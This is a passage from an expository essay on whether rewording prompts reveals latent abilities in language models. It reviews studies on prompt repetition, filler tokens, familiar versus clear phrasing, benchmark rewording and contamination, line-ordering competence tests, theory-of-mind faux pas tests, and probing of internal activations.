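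Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it in none, counting only differences with a p-value below 0.1 on McNemar's test. If repetition had no effect, chance would produce about seven such differences, with gains and losses equally likely. The largest published gain, from 21.33 to 97.33 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, came from a task in which the model reads a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. Leviathan and colleagues designed that task to show the benefit of repetition, so it's a poor guide to the usual gain.

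The likely explanation is that these models process text in one direction, so the internal representation of each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. In the first copy, the model processes all 50 names before it reaches the question, so nothing yet marks the 25th as relevant. Once it reaches the question, it can use its representations of the names but can't revise them. In the second copy, every name comes after a complete statement of the question.

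Two further results fit this explanation. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. Without repetition, a model given that order processes the options before it has seen the question. Leviathan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shaier that repeated only the question and found no gain. If the question was already at the end of the prompt, repeating it would not have let the model process the earlier text again.

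This is good evidence for a modest latent capability. Repeating the prompt adds no hint, clarification or reasoning by a rewriter. It doesn't make the wording more familiar either, since few texts state every question twice. Gemini must already have been able to find the 25th name, and the usual way of presenting the task hid that ability.

The result also provides a useful control, a rewrite that changes the text without clarifying it and so measures the effect of the change alone. In Rephrase and Respond, the model rewords the question before answering it, so some of the gain may come from reading the question twice, whatever the new wording. Researchers could test this by comparing the reworded question with an exact copy of the original in the same position.

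### Dots, counting and blank images

A repeated prompt is also longer, which gives the model more positions at which to compute. To check whether length alone helped, Leviathan and colleagues added periods after the question until the prompt was as long as the repeated one, but accuracy didn't improve.

Newer models, however, sometimes answer better when given meaningless text. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition math problems immediately, without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent when the prompt included filler such as a count from 1 upward. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helps some open models too, but only if it comes between the question and the answer. That makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because it processes any earlier filler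 before it has read the question.

Leviathan and colleagues put their periods after the question, so position can't explain why the periods had no effect. The difference in results may come from the models or the tasks. Greenblatt notes that earlier studies found no benefit from filler in models released before 2024.

If filler works, part of the gain from repetition may come from extra computation. The gain would still show a latent capability, since a row of dots contains no information about the answer. But the obstacle would be too little processing before the answer, which is a different problem from having to read the list before the question.

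### With reasoning switched on

The benefit of repetition mostly disappears when models can reason in writing. Leviathan and colleagues ran 28 tests in which they asked models to think step by step. Repetition improved results in five, worsened them in one, and made no significant difference in the other 22. They suggest this is because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which already gives them a second copy.

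Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group of researchers, found the same pattern in *Replay Before You Reply*. Repeating text questions for Qwen2.5-32B raised its scores on five benchmarks by an average of 3.1 points when it was told to answer directly, but only 0.7 when it was free to reason. They then repeated both the image and the question for a related model that also handles images, and the gain was 1.3 points with direct answers and 1.4 with reasoning allowed. Their explanation is that a model can restate a question in its reasoning but can't process the image again, so it needs a second copy of the image to process it in light of the question.

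The image experiments also support the idea that extra positions help. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, putting a blank white image between two copies of the question raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 points over the two copies alone, but with Qwen2.5-VL-32B it added only 0.1.

A model doesn't necessarily gain from repeating the question in its own reasoning. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on very long math problems duplicated text from the prompt. Accuracy was between 55 and 64 percent when the overlap rate was below 0.4, then fell to 11 percent and eventually to zero as the overlap grew. The copying may not have caused the errors, since the model may copy more when it is already failing to solve the problem.

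### Misleading instructions and random labels

Two studies from 2022, both summarized in *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023), suggested that the meaning of a prompt matters surprisingly little. Webson and Pavlick gave models an instruction and a few worked examples of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The models did reasonably well even when the instruction was irrelevant or misleading. Models with extra training in following instructions were less affected by changes in wording, but they also did well with misleading instructions.

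Min and colleagues looked at the worked examples instead. The examples helped models by showing the format, the kind of text to expect and the possible labels, but they apparently didn't have to be labeled correctly. Film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random could still help a model classify the next review.

These findings are often taken as evidence that models respond to form, but we would also expect them if the model already had the skill. A model can't learn to recognize a negative review from randomly labeled examples, so if it classifies the next review correctly, it must have learned how during training, and the form of the examples only triggers that ability.

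Later work found that meaning can matter a lot to instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following instructions. Leidinger and colleagues tested five models, two of them instruction-tuned, without giving them any worked examples. One task was to answer yes or no to whether a film review was positive. The smaller instruction-tuned model, OPT-IML 1.3b, had been trained on two collections of reviews, IMDB and SST. On IMDB, it scored 93.0 percent with no instruction, about the same as with most instructions. On SST, it scored 12.8 percent with no instruction and about 93 percent with a typical question.

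Guessing would get 50 percent right, so a model that gets only 12.8 percent right can clearly tell the two kinds of review apart but has "yes" and "no" reversed. The model could already judge reviews without the instruction, but the instruction's meaning was essential for establishing what "yes" meant.

### Do models do better with familiar wording?

Wording can also help by resembling a model's training data. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that prompts work better when they have lower perplexity, meaning that the model assigns their text a higher probability. They reworded the instructions for each task about a hundred times and measured the perplexity of each prompt. ReQueR uses the same measure to detect leaked answers.

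When OPT-175B sorted news articles by topic, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy was −0.77, so less surprising prompts tended to do better. On film reviews, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.14. Compared with the average handwritten prompt, using the three least surprising prompts for each task raised accuracy by about 2 points overall, but lowered it by 12.5 points on the news task with Bloom.

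Familiarity and clarity are hard to separate in these experiments. On the news task, the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" scored 40.9 percent, while "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" scored 71.2 percent. The second question also makes it much clearer that the answer should be a label. In a translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the word to translate were less surprising to the model and more successful. Quotation marks are common in such sentences, but they also show the model exactly which word to translate.

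Leidinger and colleagues varied one feature of the prompt at a time and found no general link between accuracy and perplexity, word frequency, ambiguity or length. Yet replacing "may" with "might" in the instruction lowered OPT-30b's accuracy on SST from 82 to 66 percent. The larger instruction-tuned model reached 92.9 percent accuracy on IMDB when asked about a "movie appraisal", but 88.8 percent with the much more common "movie review". So wording can matter even when neither meaning nor familiarity explains the difference.

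A recent study found a more consistent advantage for common words. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini reword grade-school math problems from GSM8K in 20 ways, then kept the versions with the most common and the rarest words. They measured frequency with a geometric mean:

frequency of a sentence = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of its K words in ordinary text. The comparison used only the 738 problems for which three annotators agreed that both versions meant the same as the original. All three models compared scored about 8 points higher with the common wording. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 71.5 percent right with common words and 63.6 percent with rare ones.

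However, the rewriter was told to use "more common, simpler words" in one set and "less common, more complex words" in the other. The two sets differed by two school grades on a standard readability formula, so the common versions may have been easier to understand as well as more familiar. Because the comparison is between two rewrites, it also can't show whether common words helped or rare words hurt. The formula for word familiarity ignores word order, so a scrambled sentence gets the same score as the original. It therefore doesn't measure whether the whole question looks like a familiar exercise.

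Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved a problem written with rare words, it also solved the version with common ones. For DeepSeek-V3, this means about 59 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. Nearly every other rewriting experiment produces changes in both directions, so this result needs replication.

The best way to isolate familiarity is to control the model's training data. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from scratch, one on English documents and the other on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. On the science benchmark ARC-Easy, the first scored 72.3 percent and the second 70.0. A model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability, so it can lose points because the benchmark's phrasing is unfamiliar.

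Janeiro and colleagues then gave every option, right or wrong, several phrasings and used the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The two models now scored 70.4 and 70.3 percent. If translating the documents twice had lost information, the second model should still have been behind. The original gap of 2.3 points therefore seems to come almost entirely from familiar phrasing. The result on another benchmark, HellaSwag, was less clear, since the first model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point lead for the second.

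This shows that familiarity can raise a score by a few points when knowledge is the same. The experiment varied the phrasing of the answer options, but it didn't reword the questions or ask the models to write out solutions.

### Familiar but unclear

If familiarity produces the gain from rewriting, a familiar but unclear version of a question should help as much as a clear one. To test this, researchers would need four versions of each question. Here is a set for the pen problem.

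| | Familiar phrasing | Unfamiliar phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Dana needs exactly 28 pens. Pens come in packs of 6 and packs of 10. What is the fewest packs she can buy? | To own 28 pens, no more and no fewer, from 6-packs and 10-packs, Dana must buy at minimum how many packs? |
| **Unclear** | Dana needs 28 pens. Pens come in packs of 6 and packs of 10. How many packs should she buy? | Of 6-packs and 10-packs, wanting 28 pens, Dana should buy how many? |

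If only familiarity helped, the gain would appear equally in both versions in the left column, and if only clarity helped, it would appear in both versions in the top row. Researchers would have to count every reasonable answer to the unclear versions as correct.

None of the familiarity studies above makes this comparison. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) comes closest, by putting a word's familiar meaning in conflict with a stated one. The prompt gave a noun a new meaning from an unrelated category, as if "programmers" were a kind of fruit, and the model had to translate a sentence containing it. Models used the stated meaning for 70.9 percent of common words and 79.0 percent of rare ones, so familiarity had some effect. But the result depended far more on the model than on how common the word was, ranging from 24.7 percent for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98.0 percent for Gemma-3-27B.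 The experiment measured how models choose between two meanings, not whether familiar phrasing helps them solve a problem.

Technical terms also allow a comparison between meaning and familiarity, because they are rarer than everyday words but often more precise. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, collected answers to 12,000 instructions, each written in 11 versions. The instructions with high and stable scores contained more technical terms and more explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". One of their examples is "Validate function parameters", which is less ambiguous to a programmer than "Check the inputs".

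That seems to favor clarity over common words, but words like "algorithm" also identify programming tasks, and the single model that answered may have been better at those. When Xie and colleagues added precise terms and directions to coding requests, the main effect was that scores varied 40.7 percent less between versions.

Researchers can also check which words a model is responding to. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes comparing a correct and an incorrect prompt that differ in a few pivotal words, then calculating how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. If most of it comes from elsewhere in the sentence, the model may prefer the correct prompt for a reason unrelated to its meaning. Researchers could apply the same calculation to the phrase "exactly 28" in a rewritten pen question.

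### Rewording a published benchmark

Familiarity should matter most when a model has seen the benchmark itself. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD). A language model rewords every question but keeps the answer options the same, and McNemar's test checks whether the tested model's accuracy falls significantly. Such a fall is meant to show that the tested model relied on the published phrasing.

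They tested 32 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When one rewriter reworded the questions, accuracy fell significantly for 22 of the 27 open models and for all five of OpenAI's. The open models lost an average of only 2.15 percent of their original score, so a model at 60 percent would drop to about 58.7. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6 to 88.4 percent. Most of each model's score therefore doesn't depend on MMLU's original phrasing.

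Even this small loss may not come from familiarity, because some of the rewrites changed the question. A question about which option is not "a characteristic of bacteria" became one about which isn't "a defining trait", and many characteristics of bacteria aren't defining. In a math problem, the equation changed from dividing 7 by the reciprocal of an integer to dividing 7 by the integer itself. As printed, neither version has a whole-number solution, though the problem requires one.

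Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked all the rewrites automatically and many by hand, and corrected those they found to be faulty. But a few undetected errors would be enough to explain the results. Suppose a share d of the rewrites are so damaged that a solver with original accuracy a can only guess among four options. Then

relative loss = d × (a − 0.25) / a

Cohen-Inger and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to lose more when questions were rewritten, and saw this as a sign that they depend more on the benchmark's phrasing. Damaged questions would produce the same pattern, because they can lower a solver's score only where it would otherwise have answered correctly. If 3 percent of the rewrites were damaged, a solver at 30 percent accuracy would lose 0.5 percent of its score, one at 60 percent would lose 1.8 percent, and one at 90 percent would lose 2.2 percent.

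The prompt also told the rewriter not to improve clarity. That's sensible for detecting familiarity, but it made any accidental change in clarity likely to be for the worse. A stronger test would reword each question in two equally unfamiliar styles and have people confirm that they could answer both versions as easily as the original.

### Old benchmarks and new ones

Contamination is a more direct form of familiarity, since the solver has seen the test questions or their answers during training. Rewriting a prompt can then help the solver recall an answer, and the gain can be mistaken for better reasoning. A gain that appears on old benchmarks but not on new ones is therefore suspicious, and Majurski and Matuszek's results roughly fit this pattern.

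However, contamination can also favor the original question. If a solver has memorized the pen question word for word, it should recall the answer more reliably from the original than from a new version, which is why C-BOD tests for a loss. Memory can produce a gain only if the rewrite resembles the training text more than the original question does. For example, a short question taken from an encyclopedia article might leave out a name that appears beside the answer in the article, and a rewrite that restores the name could help the solver recall the answer.

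Contamination can also hide a real gain. A solver that has memorized most of the answers makes few mistakes, so clearer questions can't raise its score much.

Release dates alone can't show whether familiarity explains the gain, because many older questions are also vaguer, which gives a rewrite more to clarify. They also don't show what was in the training data, because a new benchmark may reuse old exam questions and an old one may have been filtered out.

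The losses in C-BOD's own results don't match the benchmarks' ages either. Cohen-Inger and colleagues also reworded GPQA, a set of hard science questions from 2024 that they considered too new to have influenced training much. Gemma-2B fell from 34.3 to 29.1 percent on GPQA, but only from 47.3 to 46.5 percent on MMLU, which dates from 2020. If familiarity explained the losses, the older benchmark should have shown the larger one. GPQA is harder and much smaller, and a different model reworded it, so the comparison can't show that familiarity had no effect.

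A fairer comparison would pair each old question with a new one of the same type, length and difficulty, based on facts that became public only after the solver's training ended. If rewriting helped with the old questions but not the new ones, contamination would be a much better explanation than it is now. Researchers who train their own models, as Janeiro and colleagues did, could test this more directly by including a set of test questions in one model's training data, leaving it out of another's, and measuring how much the gain from rewriting differs.

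## Does the ability survive new wordings and harder cases?

One success after a rewrite is weak evidence of an ability, even on a question the solver can't have seen. Suppose an able solver gets each yes-or-no question right 95 percent of the time, while another solver guesses. A single correct answer is only 1.9 times as likely from the able solver (0.95 / 0.5). If both answer five equivalent wordings of a question and each solver's answers are independent, five correct answers are about 25 times as likely from the able solver (0.95⁵ / 0.5⁵).

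An ability should also extend to larger problems. Someone who can use a list of who stands in front of whom to work out the order of four people in a line should be able to do the same for eight. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore test a family of problems governed by one rule. They count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. No finite test can confirm that, but it can find failures and show where they begin.

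### People in a line

Jiang and Zhai's generator draws a set of first names, puts them in a random order and writes one sentence about each pair of neighbors. It then shuffles the sentences and asks about the two people at the ends of the line. A second version of each problem reverses some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again. With four people, a matched pair could look like this:

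| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cara is in front of Dan. Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cara. Is Amy in front of Dan? |
| Reworded | Bob is behind Amy. Bob is in front of Cara. Dan is behind Cara. Is Amy in front of Dan? |

This design avoids several problems with earlier experiments. The question has only one reading, and a fixed procedure does the rewording, so no rewriter can reason about the problem or choose a hint. The correct answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no". The number of people doubles from 4 to 1,024, with 200 matched pairs at each size, for 1,800 pairs in all.

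Even a mechanical rewrite can introduce errors. The paper's sample prompt has "Mark is behind Donna" where the order of the line requires "Donna is behind Mark", so the printed question has no definite answer. This is probably a misprint, since GPT-4.1 correctly answered all 200 reworded 16-person problems.

### Both right, both wrong, or one of each

Jiang and Zhai sort the pairs into three groups. R is the share in which the model gets both versions right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. It follows that

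R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

Accuracy on the two versions doesn't determine R. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0 percent on the original wording and 72.0 percent on the other, which would be possible with any R from 42 to 70 percent. The published figures imply these counts:

| GPT-5-mini | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 982 | 278 |
| **Original wrong** | 314 | 226 |

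R was 54.6 percent, D was 12.6 percent and U was 32.9 percent. Rewording changed the result on almost a third of the problems, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out. The net gain of 2 points was not statistically significant under McNemar's test.

The 592 changes cannot all be attributed to the wording, because Jiang and Zhai ran the models with some randomness in their output. When they sent each original prompt a second time, GPT-5-mini gave a different answer 24.9 percent of the time. The last column of this table shows how much more often answers differed when the wording changed.

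| Model | Different answers to two wordings | Different answers to the same prompt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 3.6% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.5% | 16.4% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.9% | 22.0% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.9% | 24.9% | 8.0 |

GPT-5-mini looks far more sensitive to wording than GPT-4.1 in the first column, but about equally sensitive in the last, because most of its instability appears even without rewording. Subtracting that instability is only a rough correction, since Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original wording, and a model may be less certain about the reworded version.

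With four people in line, GPT-4.1 got both wordings right on 97.0 percent of pairs. With 1,024 people, it scored 77.5 percent on the original wording and 68.5 percent on the other, but got both right on only 56.8 percent of the pairs with valid answers. That is close to the roughly 53 percent expected if its two answers were unrelated (0.775 × 0.685), so at that length success on one wording barely predicted success on the other.

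A low U doesn't prove competence either. A solver that always answers "yes" has a U of zero, since it gets both versions right on half the pairs and both wrong on the rest. A solver that answers "yes" at random 85 percent of the time gives both versions the same answer about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The small model Qwen3.5-9B had that level of agreement on lines of eight people, but its accuracy was below 60 percent.

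Jiang and Zhai found a similar pattern on a second task, in which models had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. For all eight models, accuracy on the two wordings differed by less than 2 points, while U ranged from 18.0 to 31.6 percent. They didn't send the same prompt twice in that experiment, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

### Changing the words for the same rule

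The effect of rewording also depended on the vocabulary. When sentences used "in front of" and "behind", reversing some of them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1 to 89.8 percent. With "left" and "right", the same kind of change raised it from 70.9 to 83.8 percent. GPT-4.1 had already shown that it could order things when the prompts used "in front of", so its trouble was with the original left-and-right prompts. A researcher who had tested only "left" and "right" could have concluded from the 13-point gain that rewriting brings out a hidden ability to order things.

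Familiar words weren't always necessary. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1 percent with a made-up comparison, "more zorbic than". With made-up directions such as "vorpward of", accuracy on the reworded version was only 54.6 percent, even though the prompt explained which directions were opposites.

Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems in six vocabularies, including "left" and "right", and tested it on "in front of" and "behind". It scored 100 percent on the vocabularies it was trained on, but its score on the new one rose only from 55.6 to 56.4 percent. Surface pattern matching predicts this result, since the new problems used the same rule with different words.

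Reinforcement learning on 19 other vocabularies worked much better, raising accuracy on "in front of" from 55.6 to 81.2 percent. The model had learned something that carried over to new words, but on lines of 256 people or more, its answers to the two wordings agreed no more often than expected by chance.

### Longer lines

The models in the main experiment answered without writing out any reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4, which lets users set how much it reasons before answering. The table gives its accuracy on the original and reworded versions.

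| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original / reworded | 2,048 people: original / reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 67.0% / 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 64.5% / 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 85.0% / 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 94.0% / 65.0% |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect up to 1,024 people, so the weaker results without reasoning understated what it could do. At 2,048 people, its accuracy was 94.0 percent on the original wording but 65.0 percent on the other. The published figures imply that 62 of the 200 pairs went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Unlike GPT-5-mini's changes, these went almost entirely in one direction, so random variation can't explain them. The answers also weren't cut off by a token limit.

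The rewording changed along with the number of people between 1,024 and 2,048, so a drop in performance there doesn't by itself show that the ability breaks down with size. At sizes up to 1,024, the reversed sentences all described one continuous stretch at the end of the line. At 2,048, each sentence had an even chance of being reversed, so the two phrasings were mixed along the whole line.

That mixing can lower accuracy without an increase in length. When Jiang and Zhai scattered the reversed sentences on lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reworded version with no reasoning fell from 82.6 to 74.9 percent. They didn't report the same comparison at high reasoning effort. Testing scattered sentences at 1,024 people, or a continuous stretch at 2,048, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of wording.

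A longer line also doesn't require a longer chain of reasoning, because the questions have a shortcut. Everyone in the middle of the line appears in two sentences, but the people at the ends appear in only one. To decide whether Amy is in front of Dan, a solver can find the one sentence about Amy. If that sentence puts her in front of Bob, she must be first in line, and the answer is "yes". The solver has to find one sentence among 1,023, but it never has to work out the full order of the line.

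Jiang and Zhai acknowledge the shortcut and describe the number of people as a measure of input size, not of reasoning steps. They also point out that the cause of a failure is unclear. The solver may have missed the sentence about Amy, misread "behind" or leaned toward one answer. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would remove the shortcut, since each of them is in front of one neighbor and behind another.

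An earlier version of the generator allowed an even easier shortcut, because the list of names at the start of each prompt followed the order the people stood in. After training on these prompts, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99 percent at every size up to 2,048, in both wordings. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, it scored 62.3 percent on the original wording and 66.1 percent on the other, only a few points better than before training.

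They credit the matched wordings with revealing the problem. But when both versions listed the names in order, the trained model gave the same answer to both 99.9 percent of the time. Consistency across wordings is evidence against a shortcut only if the wordings differ in the feature the shortcut uses.

### Curtains and a school reunion

The answers can also contain a shortcut. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, ran into this problem after a very successful rewrite. The AI systems they tested are now old, but the way they handled the problem is still a good example for other experiments. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. One of their tests used stories about a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something.

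In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is "no". GPT-4 did much worse than people on this test, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. Llama 2 did better than people, scoring perfectly in 14 of 15 runs, though it was the weakest of the three models on most of the other tests.

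Of the GPT models' 349 wrong answers, only two were that the speaker knew. Nearly all the rest were that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, might consider both possibilities equally likely, or might recognize the more likely one but be too cautious to commit to it.

To test these explanations, researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail, and one that didn't favor either possibility should answer that they were equally likely. GPT-4 chose "didn't know" every time, as the third explanation predicts. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it missed the faux pas in about 9 percent of cases.

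The new question changes the meaning of the old one, because it asks for the likelier explanation rather than a definite fact. The old question was arguably flawed. In Nature Human Behaviour's published *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer agreed with GPT-4 that another of the stories didn't settle what the speaker knew, and only 78 percent of people had given the expected answer to that story's question. The rewrite therefore partly repaired the question, but GPT-4 still had to work out the likelier answer itself.

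Another reviewer, however, objected that the correct answer was always the same. When the reviewer asked GPT-4, without supplying a story, whether someone in "the story" had said something they shouldn't have, it almost always answered "yes". Strachan and colleagues had scored a different question, so this bias toward "yes" couldn't explain their results. But they accepted that a bias toward "didn't know" could explain both GPT-4's perfect score on the new question and Llama 2's on the old one.

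They therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school and later became confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. Only her remark changes:

| Ending | What Amanda says to Michael | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | She remembers an awkward boy who wrote poetry, and hopes he hasn't come | She doesn't know that this is Michael |
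| Neutral | She asks where the bar is | Nothing either way |
| Knowledge implied | She asks whether he still writes poetry | She knows who he is |

Each model saw every version 15 times in separate conversations, and 900 people each answered one version. GPT-4, like the people, chose "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. A fixed preference for "didn't know" can't produce these differences. GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of the 90 neutral trials, compared with 6 for the faux pas and 17 for implied knowledge.

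Llama 2 also chose "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so its answers depended partly on the story. But its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge. It also said in every trial that someone had made an offensive remark, even when Amanda had only asked for the bar. Llama 2 had scored above both GPT-4 and people on the original test, and Strachan and colleagues concluded that this superiority was illusory.

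Later work supports the first part of their result better than the second. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in November 2023 on another version of the faux pas test and told it to give the single most likely answer. It scored 92 percent in both English and German, compared with the roughly 60 percent they cite from Strachan and colleagues. The higher score is consistent with GPT-4 having been too cautious before, but the instructions, the questions, the scoring and possibly the model had all changed. The test includes ten control stories without a faux pas, but the published scores cover only stories with one, so they can't rule out a bias toward reporting a faux pas.

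*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new variations on false-belief tests, in case the models had seen the published ones during training. Newer models trained to reason before answering were consistently less affected by changes to the prompt or the task. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

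### When the favored answer is wrong

A rewrite that makes one answer more attractive will raise the score wherever that answer is correct. It therefore has to face questions on which the same answer is wrong. Imagine a solver that gets 60 percent of faux pas stories right and 80 percent of the stories in which the speaker knew. Two rewrites each raise its score on the faux pas stories by 30 points:

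| Question given to the solver | Speaker didn't know | Speaker knew | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Rewrite that only favors "didn't know" | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Rewrite that brings out an ability | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The two rewrites would score equally well on a benchmark made up only of faux pas stories. Adding stories with the opposite answer shows that the first rewrite does not improve overall performance.

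GPT-4.1's results on the ordering task show how large such a bias can be. With the original left-and-right wording, it answered "yes" to 78 percent of the questions, though "yes" was correct for only half. Given its overall accuracy of 70.9 percent, this implies that it got about 99 percent of the "yes" questions right and 43 percent of the "no" questions. If Jiang and Zhai had asked only questions whose answer was "yes", GPT-4.1 would have had a nearly perfect score.

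A small change in phrasing can create this kind of bias. Trott, Taylor and colleagues report in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) that "John thinks..." favors the answer that John has a false belief more than "John looks in the..." does. The effect in people was within the range they found in 41 language models. A rewriter that changed "looks" to "thinks" could therefore raise accuracy on stories about false beliefs and lower it on stories in which John knows the truth.

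The best reversed items differ from the originals in a single relevant detail. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) describes a guest who doesn't realize that the hosts have baked an apple pie and tells them it is the only cake the guest doesn't like. If the hosts have made a cheesecake instead, the same remark is harmless. A solver that responds only to the familiar story pattern will report a faux pas in both cases.

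Researchers should try reversed items on people first, because an altered story can be confusing for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people altered versions of a well-known false-belief test, for example with the hidden object in a transparent container. The GPT models did badly, as earlier critics had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Some of the altered stories depend on physical details as well as on what a character believes, so a wrong answer needn't mean that the solver has lost track of the belief.

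The same rule applies to a rewriter that clarifies the pen question by adding "exactly". If a benchmark always scores the exact reading as correct, adding that word to every question would look like skilled interpretation. A fair test would also include a question about a teacher who needs a pen for each of 28 pupils and doesn't mind having some left over. The correct answer to that question is three packs, but a rewriter that adds "exactly" by default will lead the solver to answer four.

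## What can the model's internal states add?

Most of the tests so far use only a solver's answers. If a solver answers that Dana should buy three packs, it may never have represented the possibility that she might want exactly 28 pens, or it may have represented that reading and answered 3 anyway. Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its internal states to try to tell which happened.

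A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state, for every token. The model then turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities, train a simple classifier on the activations, or change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

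### Probabilities instead of questions

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model has learned about English. The first gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The second quotes the same words and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two methods would give the same result.

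Hu and Levy tested six models, now old, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The direct measurement usually did as well as the questions or better. The less a task resembled plain word prediction, the less the two methods agreed. They concluded that failing a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. When a model has the knowledge but fails the question, that knowledge is a latent capability.

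Probabilities can also show how much a rewrite changed. A useful measure is

gap = ln [P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)]

Suppose a solver gives the right answer, 4 packs, a probability of 45 percent and the wrong answer, 3 packs, a probability of 50 percent, and a rewrite swaps the two figures. The solver's answer changes from wrong to right, but the gap in log probability only moves from −0.11 to +0.11. A rewrite that raised the probability of the right answer from 1 to 90 percent would change the score by the same amount but the gap by far more.

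The main weakness of using probabilities is that they reflect the wording of the answer as well as the solver's knowledge. In the experiment by Janeiro and colleagues, familiar phrasing of the answer options added about 2 points by itself. The probability of an immediate answer is also little evidence of what a solver could work out in writing. Many companies don't provide these probabilities, and OpenAI stopped letting users obtain them for arbitrary text from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

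Later work found an even larger gap by looking at activations. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, tested three families of models on pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". On syntax, a classifier trained on the models' activations scored 97 percent, but the models scored 56.1 percent, not far above chance, when a prompt asked them which sentence was better. Comparing the sentences' probabilities directly generally gave results in between. Extra training to follow instructions improved the models' answers about grammar but barely changed the classifier's scores.

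He et al. suggest treating the classifier's score as the ground truth about a model's competence. That goes too far because the classifier learned from many labeled sentences, while the prompted models saw no examples.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. To build one, researchers run a model on many labeled inputs, save the activations from one layer, and fit a simple formula such as

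p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state. Training chooses the numbers w and b so that p is high for inputs that have some property and low for the rest. For the pen problem, the property could be that the buyer wants no spare pens. If the probe worked on new questions, including ones the solver got wrong, the solver would seem to have the right reading even when its answer doesn't reflect it.

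But the probe may have learned the task from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only memorize them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

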